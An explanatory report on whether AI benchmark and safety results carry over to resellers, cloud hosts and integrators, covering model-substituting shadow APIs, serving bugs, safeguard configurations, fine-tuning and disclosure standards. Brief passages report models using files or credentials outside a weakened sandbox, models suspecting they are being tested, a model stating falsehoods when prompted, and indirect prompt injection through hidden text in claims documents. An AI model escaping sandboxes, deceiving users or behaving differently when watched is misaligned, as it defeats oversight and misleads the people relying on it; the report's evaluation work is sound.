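The method suits integrators because they can use prompts from their own work, and each audit in the study cost less than a dollar. They can also compare an endpoint's current answers with its answers from last month, which would catch an unannounced update even if only the developer has the weights.

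### Resellers that substitute another model

Unofficial resellers are a separate problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without the developer's authorisation, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell. It identifies 17 of them, at least 15 run by anonymous individuals, and tests three popular ones on eight models each, 24 endpoints in total.

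Researchers tested 24 endpoints by fingerprinting, which sends a model carefully chosen questions and matches its answers to a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model only loosely. The method was right 96% of the time on endpoints whose true model the researchers knew.

One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A buyer could easily have missed this, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. The gap was wider on the harder mathematics exam, where they scored 3.3% and 14.4%. A reseller can therefore swap in a cheaper model and still roughly match the advertised score on one benchmark.

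Fingerprints are better evidence that something is wrong than of which model the reseller is serving. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 had fingerprints matching GLM-4-9B, another small model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below GPT-5 on the mathematics exam. A model that small would be expected to do far worse, so the endpoints were probably serving a model that was not in the database.

An endpoint can also pass a fingerprint check and still score far below the original. All three resellers' endpoints for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they averaged about 37% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, against 83.8% on Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money. A buyer therefore needs to check both the model's identity and its performance.

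Price did not predict quality in this sample, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest link. The findings do not apply to authorised sellers, because the study excluded documented channels such as Azure OpenAI. The 17 services appear in 187 research papers, so a score that one of those papers reports for GPT-5 may belong to another model.

### Closed models

A developer that keeps its weights private has more control over how hosts serve its model, but it can still have faults. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, and they affected Anthropic's own service and two cloud hosts to very different degrees. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the figures:

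| Bug | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% at its peak | Under 0.0004% |
| Stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers | Some requests to three models | None | None |
| A fault in choosing the next word | Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly other models | None | None |

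Customers who bought Claude through a cloud host were better off on this occasion than those who bought it directly. The developer's own service doesn't necessarily run the best copy of the model, so comparing a good host with it can make the host look bad.

The first bug also shows why an average can be too reassuring. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were heavily affected and others not at all. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

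Anthropic's tests did not catch the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests, too few for an ordinary benchmark to detect. If a model that normally scores 82% failed all of those requests, its score would fall by about 0.7 points, well inside the 3.4-point margin of error on 500 tasks. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

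Anthropic fixed the routing error on its own service and Vertex by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September. For those two days, "Claude Sonnet 4" differed slightly depending on where a customer bought it. Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, so the error was not a cost-saving measure.

### The integrator's re-run

Back in the invented example, the integrator decides to check the host's endpoint for Model M. It runs the same 500 programming tasks and solves 375, or 75%, against the developer's 82%. The standard error of the gap is

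√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points,

so the 7-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors. If the endpoint and the developer's copy were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would appear about 0.7% of the time. A paired comparison could give stronger evidence. If the developer's copy alone solved 45 tasks and the host's alone solved 10, the gap would be 4.8 standard errors.

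The gap is very probably real, but the host may not have caused all of it. The integrator may have used a different scaffold or prompt. The developer's 82% may also have been the luckiest of several versions. To find out, the integrator can run the 500 tasks once more, with its own software unchanged, on the developer's endpoint:

- If that run solves 405 tasks (81%), the host's endpoint is 6 points worse under identical conditions, and the host has something to explain.
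- If it solves 380 (76%), the host accounts for at most a point or so, and most of the gap comes from the integrator's set-up or the developer's choice of score.

If the host's endpoint is the problem, a good first check is to compare its tokens per task with the developer's. An endpoint that produces half as many tokens is probably running at lower effort or hitting an output limit. The integrator may be able to fix low effort by setting the effort level explicitly. In this example, the host serves M on settings that cost less to run, so those settings are the most likely cause.

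### Who should publish the 75%

The host is best placed to publish the result for its own endpoint. It chose the settings and can correct them, and one test would serve all its customers. Its catalogue page could show both the developer's result (82%) and the endpoint's result (75%), with the settings and the date. A host may have good reasons to offer a cheaper, weaker version, and customers may want it, as long as they know which version they are buying.

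The host also has the most to lose from publishing a low score, so the integrator should not wait for the host to publish. The integrator should first send the host its own results, because the fault may be easy to repair, as Azure's was. If the gap remains, the integrator should stop quoting 82% to the insurer, since it now knows its product runs on an endpoint that does worse. Quoting 75% instead would be more honest but still not very useful to the insurer, whose claims are not programming tasks.

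The developer can make this easier by publishing a test that hosts can run, as Moonshot does. The developer of an open-weight model can't reasonably be expected to test every host, since it may not know who they all are. A closed model has few hosts, and its developer is involved in how they serve it, so Anthropic could reasonably publish a separate score for each platform.

Outside testers have the least reason to favour anyone, but they cover only some models. Artificial Analysis prioritises widely used models that many hosts serve. If M has only one or two hosts, the integrator will probably have to run the test itself.

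### Pinned versions and dated results

Version pinning means requesting a fixed release of a model, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", instead of a general name that the host can point to a newer release. If the pinned release is the one that was tested, its score still applies to the model in use. Customers seem to value stability. Li and colleagues found that older models kept receiving traffic after newer ones came out, and suggest that businesses stay with a version they have already checked in their own applications.

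Pinning a model version doesn't control how the host serves the model. It would not have protected customers from Anthropic's routing bug with Claude Sonnet 4 or Azure's effort bug with gpt-oss-120b, because neither bug was in the weights. Even for downloaded weights, the pinned version has to cover the accompanying files, since the main repair to Kimi K2's tool calls was a change to a configuration file that formats the prompt. vLLM's account therefore identifies the exact revision of the model's files and the version of the serving software.

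Recording dates helps with some of what pinning a model version misses. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers record the endpoint's address, the claimed model version, the date of access and the price tier. They also recommend keeping the raw answers and repeating a few checks every day or every few thousand requests, because a check that passes today may not pass next week. An integrator could do the same with a small fixed set of its own tasks.

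A small test set can reveal only large faults. With 100 tasks and a usual score of 75%, the difference between two independent runs has a margin of error of about 12 points. A test this size would show that a host had halved the output limit, but probably not a modest loss of precision. Comparing the answers themselves, as in Model Equality Testing, should detect smaller changes with the same number of requests.

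### Snapshots and tuning to the test

A host with a low score can fairly object that the test was a snapshot and may already be out of date. Azure's 80% was obsolete within days, and a reseller still quoting it in September 2025 would have been unfair to Microsoft. Artificial Analysis accepts that its results are snapshots, dates each one, and re-tests endpoints periodically and when a host asks.

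However, re-testing on request would push published scores up over time, because hosts have good reason to ask for another run after an unluckily low score but not after a luckily high one. Artificial Analysis always shows the latest result, so hosts can't keep their best one, but regularly re-testing every host would still be fairer.

The objection that a test is only a snapshot also applies to the developer's own score. The host published the developer's 82% for M, which comes from an older test of a copy that the customer can't buy. If a dated test of the actual endpoint is too unreliable to publish, the 82% is even less reliable.

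The other objection is that public tests reward hosts for tuning to them. This is a real worry because scores matter commercially. On its page for the model GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, Artificial Analysis leaves endpoints that score below 90% out of a chart comparing cost and speed. Hosts also know the tests in advance, so they could concentrate on the kinds of request the tests contain.

Much of this tuning would help customers, such as when a host raises its output limit or fixes its handling of tool calls to improve its score. Tuning is harmful when a host recognises the test's requests and sends them to better servers. Testers can make that harder by using private questions and ordinary customer accounts, and by not announcing when they will test. An integrator that compares answers to its own prompts is even harder to fool, because the host has never seen those prompts before.

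## Safety results and the safeguards they were measured with

An endpoint can match the developer's copy of a model on every capability test and still respond differently to a request for help with a crime. A host or integrator may be able to replace the developer's filter or leave it out. If an intermediary quotes Model M's 0.5% rate for an endpoint without the filter, where the rate is 6%, it understates the rate by a factor of twelve.

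### The configuration behind a result

A configuration is a model together with whatever protections surround it during a test. Developers commonly test four:

| Configuration | Protections present | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | None, not even trained refusals | The most a misuser could get if everything failed |
| Model alone | Trained refusals | An endpoint without filters |
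| Model with safeguards | Trained refusals, filters, monitoring | The developer's own service |
| Full product | All of these, plus a system prompt and limits on tools | One company's application |

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a company puts before every conversation. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in claude.ai, its own chat product, and found that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An integrator that uses Claude through an endpoint writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume that the claude.ai results hold for its product.

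Anthropic notes in its system card which configuration it used for each evaluation. It generally uses Mythos to measure underlying capabilities and Fable to show what ordinary customers get. But it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and more permissive safeguards than Fable in another, which leaves some doubt about what the labels mean.

A safety result also needs the date of the safeguards it was measured with, because developers change safeguards without changing the model. In August 2026, two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic loosened the filters that had been catching harmless biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related "fallbacks", in which a less capable model answers instead. A customer who had pinned the model version would have kept the same weights but seen a different rate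 of blocked requests.

### What each kind of result tells an integrator

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into computer systems. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. These findings are a reason for an integrator to keep the model's safeguards in place. Because the tests measure the most a model can do, often with its protections removed, an integrator can't use them to estimate how often its own product would give dangerous help.

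The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the outside testing organisation METR received an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version is cautious when judging danger, but the results describe the product poorly. The tests may also cover less than a summary suggests. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic ran its final safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, but did not evaluate chemical risk, so a catalogue could not accurately advertise "chemical and biological testing" for that model.

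Refusal and misuse tests measure how often a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests. Good tests also measure how often it needlessly refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Of the three kinds of result, these come closest to predicting how an integrator's product will behave, provided that the product uses the same configuration as the tested model and its users make similar requests.

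The second condition often fails. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic measured this on three of its own products, two of them for coding and office work. The rate could be very different for an insurance tool that reads medical reports, because Anthropic's August update was partly meant to stop Fable 5 from falling back when asked everyday health questions, such as how to interpret lab results.

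OpenAI warns that safety scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with those from its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. If a reseller charts a model family's refusal scores from successive cards, the differences may reflect changes in the test rather than in the models.

Behaviour tests check for faults that nobody asked for, such as bias, false statements, deception or ignoring limits. Their results depend mostly on the weights, the prompt and the tools, so a missing filter usually affects them less. But the integrator controls the prompt and the tools. Mythos 5.1, for example, was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to state things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. That result matters for an integrator whose prompt asks for reassuring messages to claimants.

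Some behaviour tests are deliberately unrealistic. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), most of which they could solve only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement between versions, but the figures don't predict how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

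An insurer would probably care most about bias. Developers usually test for bias with sets of questions, but a good score does not show that a tool recommends payment equally often for similar claims from different groups.

### Which figure applies to the insurer

The rate for the insurer's tool depends first on what the host did with the developer's filter:

| What the host did | Best estimate for the endpoint |
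|---|---|
| Kept the filter and its settings | 0.5% |
| Replaced it with its own | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Left it out | 6% |

The published success rates for harmful requests are 6% without the developer's filter and 0.5% with it, which implies that the filter misses one in twelve of the requests that would otherwise succeed. If a host's filter missed half of them, the rate would be 3%, and the host could still truthfully say that it filters harmful requests.

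If the host won't say whether the filter is on, the integrator can run a small test. Suppose it sends 50 requests like those the developer used and none succeeds. Without a filter, the chance of that would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the filter is probably on. A single success would be only weak evidence that it is off, because even at the filtered rate of 0.5%, there is about a 22% chance of at least one success in 50 requests. The integrator should get the host's permission first, since harmful requests may break the terms of use.

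Even the right figure may not measure the risk a deployer faces. Few people will ask an insurance claims tool for help with a weapon, but a claimant might hide text in a submitted document that instructs the model to recommend payment. Neither the 6% nor the 0.5% figure covers this attack, called indirect prompt injection. Anthropic tests for it separately and reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark. The company gives results for coding, computer use and browsing, so an integrator that processes insurance documents would still need its own test.

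### Safeguards on third-party clouds

Anthropic applies some of the same safeguards to its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, both on its own platforms and on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. For example, it keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists all the Fable and Mythos models from 5 to 5.2 under this rule, with exceptions only if Anthropic expressly authorises them.

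The retained data helps Anthropic find new kinds of attack that get past its filters, but retention is a drawback for customers that chose Bedrock for privacy. InfoQ (2026) reports that for every earlier Claude model on Bedrock, the data stayed with AWS and Anthropic never saw it. For Fable 5, AWS warns customers who opt in that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". An insurer that handles medical records needs to know about this transfer as much as it needs the refusal score, because the safeguard comes with the transfer.

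The filters also apply when a reseller offers the model, but what happens after a block can differ. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests on blocked topics. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, Bedrock returns a refusal code and the category of the restriction. AWS warns that refusals are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and tells customers to plan for them.

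Safeguards also affect capability scores. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its filters don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. An integrator on Bedrock that doesn't set up its own fallback gets no answer when a filter triggers, so its product could score below the published result on biology or security tasks even though the host serves the model faithfully.

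OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock seems to keep more of the safeguards inside the host's systems. HKU SPACE's copy of AWS's announcement, *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, describes automated safeguards that monitor misuse, can stop activity, and "work within the Amazon Bedrock service boundary". OpenAI also monitors all tool use in "our external deployment of Astra" for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the user did not intend. It isn't clear whether "external deployment" includes Astra when AWS serves it. A developer could settle the question by listing which safeguards apply on each platform.

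Host catalogues vary in what they pass on. AWS's page for Fable 5 describes the filters and how an application should respond to them. Its entry for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives limits, regions and prices, and sends readers to OpenAI's safety site for the rest. An integrator that read only these pages might not realize that Astra has restrictions too. OpenAI planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Google does something similar with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all three developers have separate access tiers for their models' most cyber-capable configurations. A reseller therefore has to know which tier it sells before it quotes a safety result.

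Some resellers and integrators pass on the developer's system card. Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation* (2026) links to the card for each model Ask Sage can supply to customers, many of them on government-approved clouds, and marks the models that have none. This is useful, but Ask Sage tells customers that hosting "doesn't change the model" and that "the same system card applies". Identical weights support the card's results for the model alone, but they don't show that the filters behind its other results are running on a government cloud.

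ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, states in its *Third Party LLM Model Cards* that it offers third-party models "as-is" and has not fine-tuned or modified them. For GPT-5.2, it names Microsoft Azure as the provider and OpenAI's system card as the source. A customer can see that three companies are involved and ask each one which safeguards it adds.

Open-weight models may come without the developer's safeguards. Meta did not design Llama 4 for use on its own and recommends adding its separate safety tools, such as Llama Guard, according to the summary of the model card in ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation*. An integrator that downloads only the weights should quote only results measured on the model alone.

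### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. The integrator might fine-tune M on an insurer's past decisions so that M's recommendations follow the insurer's style. This training adjusts the same weights that produce M's refusals, so it can weaken those refusals even if none of the examples is harmful. Fine-tuning can also introduce faults. For example, if past claims handlers treated some groups unfairly, M may learn to do the same.

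Training a model for one trait can change another. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to stop refusing so that they can measure its dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI's o1 scored better on two chemical and biological evaluations with its safety measures than without them, and suggests that training a model to be "helpful only" may make it less capable.

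The developer's filter is outside the weights, so fine-tuning leaves it intact, but the combined result still changes. Suppose that fine-tuning raised M's rate without the filter from 6% to 18%, and that the filter still missed one in twelve. The rate with the filter would rise from 0.5% to

18% × 1/12 = 1.5%.

The assumption about the filter is optimistic, because a fine-tuned model may phrase its answers in ways the filter has not met.

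An integrator that fine-tunes M should therefore stop quoting both of the developer's figures until it has tested its own version. It needs enough requests to see a change. With 200 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 200 after, a rise from 6% to 12% would be 6 points with a standard error of

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points.

That is just enough to show that the rate had risen. A smaller test could miss a doubling. If the host allows it, the integrator should run the comparison with the filter off, since a weakened model is easier to detect when the filter isn't hiding most of its failures. The integrator should then test the complete product with the filter on, because the insurer will use it that way.

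### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would indicate a dangerous capability |
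| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test has and who wrote the answer key |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which model version and safeguards the testers used |
| Performance | 3 | The average or maximum score, with a margin of error |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. Some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders.

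The elicitation group matters most to intermediaries. A developer must state whether any version of the model it tested was identical to the one it released, and whether that version had all, some or almost none of the release safeguards. If it tested only a different version, it must also estimate how far that version's capabilities differ from the released model's to get full marks. The developer must list the safeguards that were active in each evaluation and state whether the testers tried to bypass them. Full marks also require it to describe how hard they tried. If the model refused some questions, the developer should report the extent of the refusals, because a low score may otherwise be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

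The developer must describe its prompts, tools and scaffolds. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. The result without safeguards shows what could happen if someone bypassed them, and comparing the two results shows how much the safeguards help.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard. Usually two of the researchers scored each evaluation independently, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. They co-wrote the standard, so an outsider might score some criteria differently.

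| Report | Criteria met at least partly, best-reported evaluation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Sixteen of the criteria were each met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully, so each developer could improve by copying the others. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. None gave a sample question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what evidence would have disproved its conclusions.

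OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had a single correct choice. The test's makers later recommended a harder version that requires selecting all the correct choices, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report did not include these scores, so a reader would have thought that o3 knew no more about virology than o1.

These scores are old, and developers have published many reports since. In 2026, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews the cards' transparency and verifiability, not the models themselves. Applying STREAM to the same cards would make progress since 2025 easier to measure.

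STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A badly designed test can score full marks if the report describes it completely, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe. STREAM also covers only one document at a time, so a human baseline published elsewhere earns no credit. That rule suits resellers, whose customers are unlikely to look for a second document.

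### Reasons to withhold results

Developers have security reasons for keeping some details private, apart from the trade-secret protection that some laws allow. A test question about weapons can reveal dangerous information. A description of how testers got past a filter can serve as instructions for doing it again. Publishing a model's strongest topics may attract people who would not otherwise have tried to misuse it.

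This is a good argument for withholding test questions and attack methods, but a much weaker one for withholding scores or configurations. Attackers learn little from being told that a filter was on during a test, since anyone who sends a blocked request to Fable 5 on Bedrock gets a refusal that names the category. Many of the details that Reed and colleagues found missing were also harmless to disclose, such as the number of questions in a public benchmark, so security cannot explain their omission.

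The hardest case for disclosure is an unprotected endpoint. If a catalogue listed one host's copy of M at 0.5% and another's at 6%, a misuser would know which one to use. But misusers can find weak endpoints by trying them, while the insurer would not think to check. The host could reasonably have a short period to fix the endpoint before anyone publishes the figure, but after that its customers should be told.

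Developers may also worry that customers will treat a pass as a guarantee. A brochure could easily turn M's 0.5% into "99.5% safe", although the figure covers only one set of requests sent to one configuration on one date. But a customer who gets no figure may have only the seller's general claims. Disclosing the result with the configuration and a sentence on what the test left out would reduce misunderstanding more than withholding the figure.

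### Graded disclosure

Developers can give different readers different amounts of detail. McCaslin and colleagues propose a simple version, in which the developer leaves sensitive details out of its public report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and prints that body's statement about what it saw. A report that does this is not marked down for the omissions.

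Some developers already do part of this. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions and has outside experts review them under certain conditions. Anthropic also vets customers who want access without some of its filters, checking whether the organisation is legitimate and how well it protects information. A developer could use the same checks to decide who may see detailed safety results. Customers who buy access without those filters especially need these results, because results measured with the filters on don't apply to them.

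For M, the public summary could give both rates, the safeguards in place for each, and the date. Hosts and integrators who sign a confidentiality agreement could see the filter's settings and the results for each type of request. The test questions and successful attacks would go only to outside testers.

Confidentiality agreements have two weaknesses in a chain of sellers. A document is more likely to leak as more integrators receive it, so the developer should not use this tier for anything that would seriously help an attacker. An agreement can also stop the integrator from telling the insurer what it has learned. If the integrator learns from a confidential annex that the host runs M without the filter, it may know that the 0.5% is wrong for its product but be unable to explain why. The public summary therefore has to include the configuration, and the host's agreement should let the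 integrator tell its own customers which safeguards are running.

The value of an outside tester's statement also depends on the tester's access. If the tester examined an earlier version, as METR did with Mythos 5.2, or had too little time, customers may trust its statement too much. The statement should specify the version and configuration tested, how long the tester had, and which details the developer withheld.

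## What a sufficient disclosure contains

A useful score comes with its test settings, its margin of error and a list of the safeguards that were running. Attaching every such detail to every score would produce another 200-page document, so a developer needs a way to decide which details a reseller or deployer must have.

### The sufficiency test

A disclosure is sufficient for a recipient if it lets them determine whether the reported score applies to their own use and whether they could re-run the test and get roughly the same result.

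To answer the applicability question for Model M's 82%, the integrator has to compare the test with its own product wherever the two could differ:

- **Work:** what the tasks asked for and what counted as success.
- **Version:** whether the tested model is the one on sale.
- **Settings:** reasoning effort, tools, scaffold and number of attempts.
- **Safeguards:** which filters were running.
- **Endpoint:** whose copy of the model the tester used, and when.
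- **Luck:** how many tasks there were, and how many versions or runs the developer chose from.

A disclosure that lets the recipient re-run an evaluation needs finer detail, including the exact task set, prompts, temperature, output limit and grader, and the result for each task. Batzner and colleagues re-ran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared each answer with the official record. On one benchmark, the same published recipe had selected different examples because the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order. On another, the official record for one model family held only empty answers, all scored zero, while the re-run produced real answers with low scores. Identifying these problems required the individual answers, because the overall scores would have shown only that something differed.

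Whether a deployer can repeat a test and whether the test applies to its use are separate questions. Anyone can re-run a public programming benchmark, but an insurer would learn almost nothing from it about how the model handles claims. A private test on real claims might apply perfectly but be impossible to repeat because the claims are confidential. In that case, the best substitute for a re-run is a statement from a named outside tester who has seen the data.

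A disclosure also passes the test if it leads the recipient to conclude that the figure does not apply. The insurer can't run the 500 tasks, but it has no reason to once it knows they are programming tasks.

### From model cards to Evaluation Cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that each trained model come with a model card, a short account of its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. This suited models with a single job, such as detecting smiles in photographs, but current models have far more results to describe. Reuel and colleagues found 213 reported results for GPT-5 alone, on 118 benchmarks, from 19 organisations.

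Later formats each covered one part of the problem, such as datasheets for training data or STREAM for weapons tests. Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues published in June 2026, are meant to bring the parts together. The name refers to both a long checklist and a working website, and the two require different information.

The checklist draws on 52 papers, from which the researchers extracted 730 recommendations. It follows an evaluation from design to publication, and its items on transparency include several that matter to intermediaries:

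- Did the developer test earlier versions of the model without reporting the results?
- Did the reported results come from a version other than the released one?
- When did each audience receive the results?
- Did legal or strategic limits keep some evaluations unpublished?

The timing item is easy to overlook. A host that received M's results a month before launch may have built its catalogue page from a draft. With a dated list of recipients, the developer would know whom to contact about changes.

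The website does not collect these items. It builds its cards automatically from public records, and the researchers left out decisions that are rarely documented publicly so that evaluators would not have another form to fill in. Such a card could not by itself have revealed that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

The website instead computes four signals for the results it holds:

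| Signal | What it checks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and output limit, plus the test software, plan and limits for agents | Ignores hardware and random seeds |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and result have entries | Measures documentation, not the quality of the test |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | Relies on what reporters state about themselves |
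| Comparability | Whether reported scores differ by more than 5 points | Ignores chance variation |

The fixed 5-point threshold is crude, because chance alone could make two single runs of the same model differ by more than that on a 66-task benchmark. But some of the gaps above the threshold are far too large to be explained by chance. Three sources report MMLU-Pro scores of 76.4%, 70.4% and 12.0% for QwQ-32B, and a reseller who had seen only one of these scores would have had no reason to doubt it.

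Readers can view the signals in two ways. The research view lists the missing settings by name. The summary view, meant for officials and other non-specialists, describes the same gap in a sentence that a buyer can understand without knowing what temperature is: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

### Formats that software can read

Batzner and colleagues' Every Eval Ever, which supplies most of the website's data, stores each test run as one structured file. The file records who reported the result, which model they tested, the settings and the scores. An optional companion file holds every answer. Software can then combine results from leaderboards, papers and test logs, which otherwise come in 31 different formats.

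Hugging Face, the public hub where many developers publish models, has its own format for evaluation results, which Every Eval Ever can also read. Reuel and colleagues are working to integrate Evaluation Cards with the hub.

Very few fields are required. According to the field list that Reuel and colleagues reproduce, M's developer could submit a valid record with little more than the model's name, the benchmark, the score of 0.82, a note that higher scores are better and its own name as the source. It could enter "unknown" for the version of the test software. Such a record would fail both parts of the sufficiency test.

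Batzner and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results. The cost shows in how often contributors fill in the optional fields. These are averages across the 31 formats:

| Field | Share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Identity of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the margin of error | 30% |
| Platform that served the model | 27% |
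| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |

The averages give small formats the same weight as large ones. When every result is weighted equally instead, the platform is missing from 98% of them. This is a serious gap for anyone who buys through a host, because they need the platform to know whose endpoint produced the score.

The metric field matters because one metric name can cover different calculations. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, can be calculated by averaging the same total error over either words or word fragments. Llama 2 7B scores 8.8 per word and 5.5 per word fragment, and a table headed "perplexity" could contain both figures.

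The format's strongest feature for resellers is how it handles corrections. Nobody may edit an accepted record. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a correction or retraction, and the original stays visible. If M's developer corrected its score from 82% to 78%, a catalogue that took the score from such a record and regularly checked for corrections could update its page without waiting for an email.

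### What NIST recommends

NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Smith (2026) summarises its advice in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing*. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then state whether the benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy. They should give a standard error or confidence interval and claim no more than the benchmark supports. The draft also treats internet access during a test as an important choice, because a model may find the answers online.

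The advice about proxies would have caught the brochure's mistake, since a programming benchmark is at best a distant proxy for judging insurance claims.

The draft's main readers are technical staff who run evaluations, though NIST also invited comments from procurement specialists and integrators. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers too, since evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting, certification and regulatory compliance. This is a fair complaint, because an underwriter needs a sentence explaining what a confidence interval leaves out, which a technician may already know.

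International guidance does not yet fill the gap. NAAIMES (2026), from an international network of AI evaluation bodies, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope and refers readers to NIST's draft on some of the difficulties of testing agents.

A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides templates for describing datasets and models. It defines a model as its architecture and weights, which excludes any filter placed around it. The model template would therefore cover M's 6% rate of harmful answers but not the 0.5% rate, which describes a model plus a filter. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation of whole systems is too immature to standardise. This is probably true, but deployers always buy a system.

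The templates are voluntary. Comments closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST plans to submit the final version to the US committee that contributes to international AI standards.

### What developers actually disclose

The broadest measure is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. It scores companies on 100 indicators, one point each, covering how they build a model, the model itself and what happens after release. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

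The fall in the average overstates how much individual companies changed. The researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine averaged about 50. Some companies did become much less open by the index's measure. Mistral fell 37 points and Meta fell 29, while IBM and Writer improved.

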